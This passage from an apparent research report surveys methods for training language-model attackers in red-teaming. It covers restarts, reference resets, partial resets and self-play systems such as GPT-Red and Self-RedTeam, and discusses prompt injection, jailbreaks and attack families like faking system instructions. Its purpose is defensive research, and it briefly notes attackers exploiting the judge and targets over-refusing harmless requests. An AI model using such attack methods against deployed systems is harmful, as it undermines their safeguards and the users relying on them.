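Unlike the GFlowNet it is compared with, Active Attacks patches the target, restarts the attacker and empties the buffer. Yun and colleagues vary the attacker model, classifier, training objective and number of rounds, but neither the paper nor its appendix reports a run where the attacker continues against a patched target or restarts against an unpatched one. So we don't know how much of the gain comes from restarting.

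Tava supplies part of the missing comparison. Its attackers were all continued rather than restarted, some with patches and some without. At the full learning rate, both groups lost nearly half their spread by update 24. Patching alone may therefore not be enough to preserve the spread, although Tava used GRPO with small patches, and a GFlowNet might behave differently.

In the four-family example, restarting the attacker achieves little without a patch. A fresh attacker returns to 73 percent D after five rounds, while a continuing one reaches 96 percent. Patching moves both attackers to C, and restarting then keeps B at 25 percent instead of 8. If real attackers behave the same way, patches lead them to new attacks and restarts slow the next collapse.

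The test also favours Active Attacks. The method's first stage is a short GFlowNet run, so its second attacker already trains against a target patched with GFlowNet prompts, much like the one in the headline test. The GFlowNet baseline never trained against a patched target. This advantage is fair, because the method is meant to find what a patch missed, but an attacker that continued across rounds would have had it too.

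Results from the model fine-tuned on public prompts are weak evidence about fine-tuning on successes, because that model learned from two fixed data sets and never from its own attacks. The experiments therefore don't test iterated loops such as MART.

The results also vary a lot between runs. Several baselines have standard deviations above 40 points over three runs, and the standard deviation for the 31.28 percent result is 25.5 points. Averaging over the four targets makes the advantage over the GFlowNet more credible, but the difference between REINFORCE and the novelty bonus is too small to interpret.

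The near-perfect defence rate probably also overstates how well the patch works, because none of the attackers in these tests trained against the final patched target. The patch that Samvelyan and colleagues tested looked much weaker once they reran their search against the patched model.

The same caution applies to larger models. Yun and colleagues used the prompts found against the 1.5-billion-parameter target to patch nine other models with up to 70 billion parameters, and defence rates rose to 97–99 percent. But the test attacks also came from attackers trained against the small target, so this doesn't show how well the larger models would resist an attacker trained against them.

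### When a fresh attacker is too weak

A restart helps only if the new attacker can still break the target, and Tava's untrained attackers rarely succeeded even before patching. If a new attacker succeeded 0.1 percent of the time against a well-patched target, only one or two of Tava's 96 groups would contain a success, by this report's calculation. The code updates the attacker only when at least four groups contain a success, so it would skip nearly every update and the attacker would stay weak.

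If a restarted attacker fails, a developer could conclude that the target is safe when the attacker has just forgotten how to attack it. An attacker that continues from round to round might fail too, but its failure would be better evidence that the target is safe.

The skill an attacker builds up over several rounds probably matters most for complicated attacks. Yun and colleagues limit prompts to 20 tokens and the target's answers to 30, so their attackers have little to learn beyond asking a short question, and about four and a half hours of training each is evidently enough for that. An attack on an agent may need a believable pretext, an instruction that fits the task and several revisions. GPT-Red keeps training the same attacker, which developed its more intricate strategies only late in training. Restarting it after every patch might have kept those strategies from appearing.

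Relearning attacks after a restart also takes extra queries to the target. But a restarted attacker retries the easy attacks that a continuing one has abandoned, so it can reveal that a later patch has reopened an old weakness.

### Resets in other kinds of reinforcement learning

Researchers reset models during training before anyone did so with language-model attackers. Nikishin and colleagues studied a fault they call the primacy bias, in which an agent overfits to its earliest experience and then learns poorly from later experience. In one experiment, they collected 100 data points from a simulated four-legged runner, updated the agent 100,000 times on them, and resumed normal training. The agent still hadn't recovered after almost a million new data points.

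They also took a less extreme agent that had failed to learn and gave its stored data to a new agent. The new agent improved rapidly, so the data had been good enough to learn from, but the old agent had been unable to use them.

Their remedy is to reinitialise the network, or just its last few layers, at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. With soft actor-critic, a standard method for robot control, this raised the average score on a set of simulated tasks from 501 to 656. Performance dropped briefly after each reset and then recovered. Emptying the buffer as well made the results much worse.

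Active Attacks empties its buffer, which doesn't conflict with Nikishin and colleagues' finding. Their tasks never changed, so the stored rewards stayed correct, whereas patching the target makes many stored rewards wrong. Rerunning the stored prompts on the patched target, as Lee and colleagues do for a new target, might be better than keeping the buffer unchanged or emptying it.

The comparison with attackers has other limits. Nikishin and colleagues could start again from random weights because their networks were small, but a language model with random weights can't write a sentence. Resets also helped most when the agent trained many times on the same data, while Tava's code uses each sampled attack only once. Nikishin and colleagues measured the benefit as a higher score, which doesn't show whether resets increase variety.

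### Resetting the reference model

A developer can also keep the current weights and reset the reference model in the KL penalty. *Scaling Up RL*, a 2025 study of long training runs on reasoning problems, does this when scores fall suddenly, or when they stall and the KL divergence jumps. It makes the current model the new reference and resets the optimiser, and training can then continue.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give a theoretical reason for such resets. They measure coverage by the average number of attempts a model needs to produce one of the best answers, which is narrower than coverage of all existing failures. They prove that REINFORCE can steadily raise the average reward while the number of attempts needed grows exponentially. In their example, the starting model needs at most six attempts, but training makes the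 best answer extremely rare before its probability eventually recovers.

This happens even with exact gradients, not only after an unlucky batch. The update to an answer depends on how often the model writes it, so an answer that has become rare recovers slowly. A fixed KL penalty doesn't solve the problem, because a penalty weak enough to permit a nearly optimal reward can also let the best answer almost disappear. A continuing attacker could face a similar difficulty after a patch if earlier training had nearly eliminated the attack family that now works best.

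Huang and colleagues' solution is to use a strong KL penalty and repeatedly reset its reference to the newest model. The model then moves only a short way in each stage but can still reach the best answer. If each stage reaches its optimum, k stages with penalty weight β end at the optimum for a single penalty of weight β/k against the original model, much as repeated fine-tuning on successes amounts to a weakening KL penalty. In the four-family example, ten stages at β = 0.5 end with family D at 96 percent. The resets make it easier to reach the best family, but the drawback for red-teaming is that each one also makes the attacker's current mix of attacks the new reference, so nothing pulls the attacker back towards the families it has dropped.

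The two methods share an optimum but perform differently in practice. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares reference resets with a penalty that shrinks to β/i in stage i while the original model remains the reference. The shrinking penalty beat a fixed one, but resets did better than both. The paper's suggested explanation is that resets keep the model near answers that the reward model scores reliably. Reference resets might therefore make an attacker exploit the judge less, even as its attacks become less varied.

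### Middle courses

The developer can restart from a checkpoint that has some skill but whose attacks haven't yet narrowed. Only one of the three attackers in Tava's first study was in that state after eight updates, so the developer can't rely on a fixed number of updates and has to save checkpoints and measure their skill and variety.

A partial reset moves the weights some of the way back:

new weights = α × current weights + (1 − α) × starting weights

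Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, use this for language models that train several times on the same batch of maths problems. On a test of school-level problems, the model scored 38.3 percent with a full reset before each pass (α = 0) and 41.7 percent with no reset (α = 1). Partial resets gave 43.0 percent (α = 0.5) and 43.6 percent (α = 0.75). The full reset threw away useful learning, but a partial reset improved on no reset by less than two points. The gain also depended on which weights they reset. By default they reset one component of each layer. When they reset whole layers, the score fell to 37.8 percent, about where the model had started.

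In the four-family example, suppose that halving the change in the weights also halves the change in the logarithm of each family's probability. A half-way reset after five rounds would then return the attacker to the equivalent of two and a half rounds, with D at 40 percent and an ASR of 22 percent on the patched target. That is closer to the fresh attacker's 26 percent than to the continuing attacker's 14 percent. Real weights may not follow this pattern, and large jumps can be risky. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) identifies abrupt resets of single neurons as a source of instability in long training runs, and replaces them with graded resets that depend on how useful each neuron is.

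The developer can also keep several attackers. Adapters take up little space, so the developer can save one from each round and try them all on a small batch after every patch. If the developer in the example split the attacks equally between the continuing and the fresh attacker, the ASR right after the patch would be about 20 percent, and A would still make up 21 percent of the attacks.

Yun and colleagues instead merge their attackers by fine-tuning one model on the pooled prompts. One model is easier to run than five, but the stage that contributes the most prompts influences it most. If the early, unpatched targets yield far more successes than the later ones, the merged attacker will mostly write the easy attacks again. A developer could prevent this by taking the same number of prompts from each stage.

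## Training against targets that change and against several targets at once

Patching the target between rounds changes which attacks earn a reward. A developer can also train the target alongside the attacker at every step, or train the attacker against several targets with different weaknesses. The best attack then changes over time or differs between targets, so attacks might remain varied even without a diversity bonus in the reward.

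Game theory treats this kind of training as a contest over one number, which the attacker tries to raise and the target tries to lower:

max over attackers, min over targets: average harm of the target's answers

At a Nash equilibrium, neither the attacker nor the target can improve its result by changing alone. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* proves that the target answers every prompt safely at such an equilibrium, because otherwise it could do better by refusing everything. The proof counts a refusal as safe, and it doesn't show that training ever reaches an equilibrium. If training did reach one, the attacker would have no successes left to learn from.

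### How the game can go round in circles

Suppose the target in the four-family example can block one family completely but loses its previous patch whenever it learns a new one. The attacker always switches to the family that currently works best. The table, calculated for this report, compares this target with one that keeps every patch.

| Round | Attack if the target forgets | Attack if the target remembers |
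|---|---|---|
| 1 | D (60%) | D (60%) |
| 2 | C (40%) | C (40%) |
| 3 | D (60%) | B (30%) |
| 4 | C (40%) | A (20%) |
| 5 | D (60%) | Nothing works |

With the forgetful target, the attacker alternates between D and C forever and never tries A or B.

At the equilibrium of this game, by contrast, the target blocks B 11 percent of the time, C 33 percent and D 56 percent. All three then work equally often (27 percent), so the attacker gains nothing by preferring one of them. The attacker has to write 44 percent B, 33 percent C and 22 percent D, or the target would do better by changing what it blocks. So variety can come from the game alone, and D, the most effective family when unblocked, is the rarest of the three. But the attacker never uses A, which works 20 percent of the time, because the other three work more often.

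Training doesn't automatically find this mix, as the alternation between D and C shows. In fictitious play, a classic remedy, each side responds to the average of its opponent's past behaviour instead of the opponent's latest version. In two-player zero-sum games, these averages approach an equilibrium.

### Self-play in GPT-Red

OpenAI's GPT-Red is the largest published attempt to train an attacker this way. At each step, the training code picks a task, a target, a goal for the attack and a place to insert the attack, such as a search result. The attacker tests drafts on that target, often seeing token probabilities as well as the target's actions, and submits one. If the attack passes the validity check, the code inserts it and lets the target continue. Reinforcement learning then updates both the attacker and the target.

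For prompt injection, the attacker earns a reward if its final attack is valid and achieves the goal. The target has to resist the attack and finish its original task, so the attacker and the target can both fail, and the game isn't strictly zero-sum. For jailbreaks, the score depends on how close the answer comes to a maximally harmful one. Wallace and colleagues list diversity among their aims for the attacker, but the reward they describe has no term for it. The run used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's recent production models.

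In a smaller controlled run, the attacker's success rate repeatedly fell when the target learned to resist a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. This is good evidence that a changing target can push an attacker to find new strategies. It doesn't show that the attacker used several strategies at once.

Wallace and colleagues also tried training only the attacker. These attackers did better against the target they had trained on but worse against others, and they were more likely to collapse onto a few strategies. The paper gives no figures for this comparison and doesn't show the runs. The claim that the finished GPT-Red writes diverse attacks rests on reading samples. Its attacks were useful as training data. After OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on them, GPT-Red's attacks on that model succeeded less than 4 percent of the time in a held-out exercise.

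Self-play evidently didn't always prevent collapse. In preliminary experiments where the attacker trained alongside a single target, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Some of the test sets for GPT-5.6 come from attackers that each specialised in one family of attacks, such as imitating the target's own reasoning or faking system instructions. It's unclear from the paper whether OpenAI intended this specialisation, but pooling several narrow attackers is one way to get a varied test.

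### Why the number of targets matters

Wallace and colleagues found that adding targets helped, especially targets robust to different kinds of attack. In one experiment, an early version of the attacker trained against nine frozen models. When the researchers tried the attacks it had found against each model on the other eight, the attacks often failed, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weakness.

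The nine targets were frozen, so any variety in the attacks came from differences between the targets, not from changes in them over time. Some of the failures to transfer could be chance, because an attack that worked once may fail on a second try against the same model. The experiment also doesn't show how varied the attacks on any one model were.

Several targets don't help every attacker. Suppose there are three versions of the target in the four-family example: one unpatched, one that blocks D, and one that blocks both C and D. An attacker that can't tell them apart does best by writing only B, which works 30 percent of the time on all three. C averages 27 percent and D only 20. An attacker that can find out which version it faces will write D, C and B respectively, and succeeds 43 percent of the time. (These figures are this report's own.)

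Adding targets can make an attacker's attacks more varied or less varied, depending on whether it can adapt to the target it is currently attacking. GPT-Red can adapt because it tests its drafts first. Pooling several targets in the reward, as RL-Hammer does, gives the attacker a stronger incentive to find one attack that works on all of them.

### A population of attackers and targets

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, keep old versions of both the attacker and the target. They start with one of each, both with 3 billion parameters. In each iteration, they train a new attacker with PPO against a mixture of all the stored targets, then a new target against a mixture of the stored attackers. They add both to the collection, measure how every attacker does against every target, and use the results to recalculate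 the mixtures. A stored target that current attackers rarely beat can therefore get more weight than an easy one.

Each new attacker starts from the same fine-tuned model. Its reward is the toxicity of the target's answers plus a diversity score, so the results can't show that the game produces variety without a diversity bonus.

Ma and colleagues compare the population with an attacker trained against a fixed target. About 55 percent of that attacker's prompts were about stealing and 23 percent about killing. The population's attackers differ more in topic. For example, OpenAI's moderation classifier labeled 4 percent of one attacker's prompts as hate speech and 47 percent of another's.

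But most of the variety was already present within each attacker. Two prompts drawn from the same attacker fall into different categories 78 percent of the time on average. By this report's calculation, drawing them from an equal mix of all five listed attackers raises this only to 83 percent, and one of the five reaches 84 percent by itself. The categories cover only the topics of the prompts, so the attackers could differ more in method than they do in topic.

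The population produced an attacker that generalised well. The attacker from the twelfth iteration succeeded on 11 to 56 percent of its third messages against eight open models it hadn't trained on, compared with 3 to 26 percent for an attacker trained against one fixed target. On average, the attacker from the fifth iteration was barely better than the fixed-target one, so the benefit seems to have come late, once the stored targets were harder to break. The success rate of human-written opening prompts against the target fell from 52 to 1 percent.

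Ma and colleagues also track exploitability, the total the two sides could gain by switching to their best responses. It fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 iterations, so by then training found few ways to beat either mixture. Low exploitability isn't evidence of good coverage, though, because an attack that PPO never finds wouldn't raise the figure.

### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam, the system in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, uses a single model as both attacker and target. The model rewrites a harmful or harmless seed prompt as the attacker, then answers the rewritten prompt as the target. In either role, it can reason privately before it writes.

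The attacker wins if the answer is harmful or if the target refuses a harmless request. It also earns reward for using the right format and for preserving whether each seed is harmful or harmless, but none for novelty. The update is a version of REINFORCE with PPO's limit on the size of each policy change and a KL penalty of 0.01. The code normalises the advantages of the two roles separately because their opposing rewards would otherwise be hard for one model to learn from.

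This is the clearest published comparison of a moving target with a fixed one. The attacker trained against a fixed target ended up with the one dominant tactic described earlier, while no tactic made up more than 30 percent of the self-play attacker's output. The self-play attacker's effective number of tactics, which gives rare tactics less weight, was 4.6, compared with 1.9 for the fixed-target attacker. Its average diversity, measured with sentence embeddings, was 17.8 percent higher.

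I think some of this difference probably has little to do with the target changing. The fixed-target attacker also became much worse at preserving whether its seed was harmful or harmless, and it turned many different seeds into prompts about disinformation campaigns. An attacker that stays closer to a varied list of seeds will look more varied whatever its strategy. The diversity scores also include failed attacks, and the self-play attacker failed more often as the target improved.

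Self-play attacks had a perplexity of 24.7 under the original model, compared with 8.6 for attacks from the fixed-target attacker. Higher perplexity means the text was harder for the model to predict, which the paper interprets as a sign of new strategies. Awkward or garbled wording would also raise perplexity, so the tactic labels are better evidence.

The same paper has the strongest evidence against the idea that a changing target is enough to keep attacks diverse. When the model played both roles without private reasoning, its attacks were the least diverse of all, even though the target was still changing. Tava's co-trained attackers also narrowed while their target received patches. A changing target removes the reward for old attacks, but the attacker still has to come up with different ones, and reasoning before writing may help with that. Self-play also made targets safer, improving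 the safety scores of four ordinary chat models by 33 to 45 percent on average.

AdvGame (Paulus et al., 2025) also trains the attacker and target against each other, but updates the attacker by preference optimisation. Preference optimisation doesn't in itself preserve rare attacks, so any lasting variety would have to come from the changing target or the choice of preference pairs.

### Whether patched attacks come back

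The best evidence against simple cycling, in which the attacker adjusts to the latest target and loses its older skills, comes from GPT-Red. On one task, Wallace and colleagues tested attackers saved at different points in training against targets saved at different points. Later attackers were better at breaking nearly all the targets, including the early ones, whereas cycling should have made them worse against some early targets. However, the test measures skill, not the variety of attacks, so an attacker with one strong method that works on every version of the target would also pass.

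Ma and colleagues see signs of cycling in their own game because the spread of results between attackers and targets grew and then shrank during training. They connect this with the "spinning top" hypothesis, which holds that players of middle strength tend to beat one another in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, while the best players don't. A growing spread is only indirect support, and to show a cycle they would have to identify three or more strategies that beat each other in turn. In their main results, later attackers mostly did better and later targets mostly resisted better.

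Cycling also depends on what a patch changes. In *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one agent attacks a web application with ten known vulnerabilities while another repairs the code. Neither agent's weights change, and both start afresh each round. The number of successful exploits still rose from five to seven over five rounds, although extra attempts alone might have found the last two. A correct repair stays in the code until somebody removes it, whereas retraining a language model to resist one attack can weaken its resistance to another.

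Replaying old successful attacks on each later target would reveal whether it has lost its resistance to them, even when the current attacker no longer writes those attacks. Keeping them in the target's training data makes this loss less likely. Keeping old targets in the attacker's training encourages the attacker to retain attacks that the newest target blocks. The old targets needn't take up much storage, because Ma and colleagues train only small adapters, but each extra target needs its own queries.
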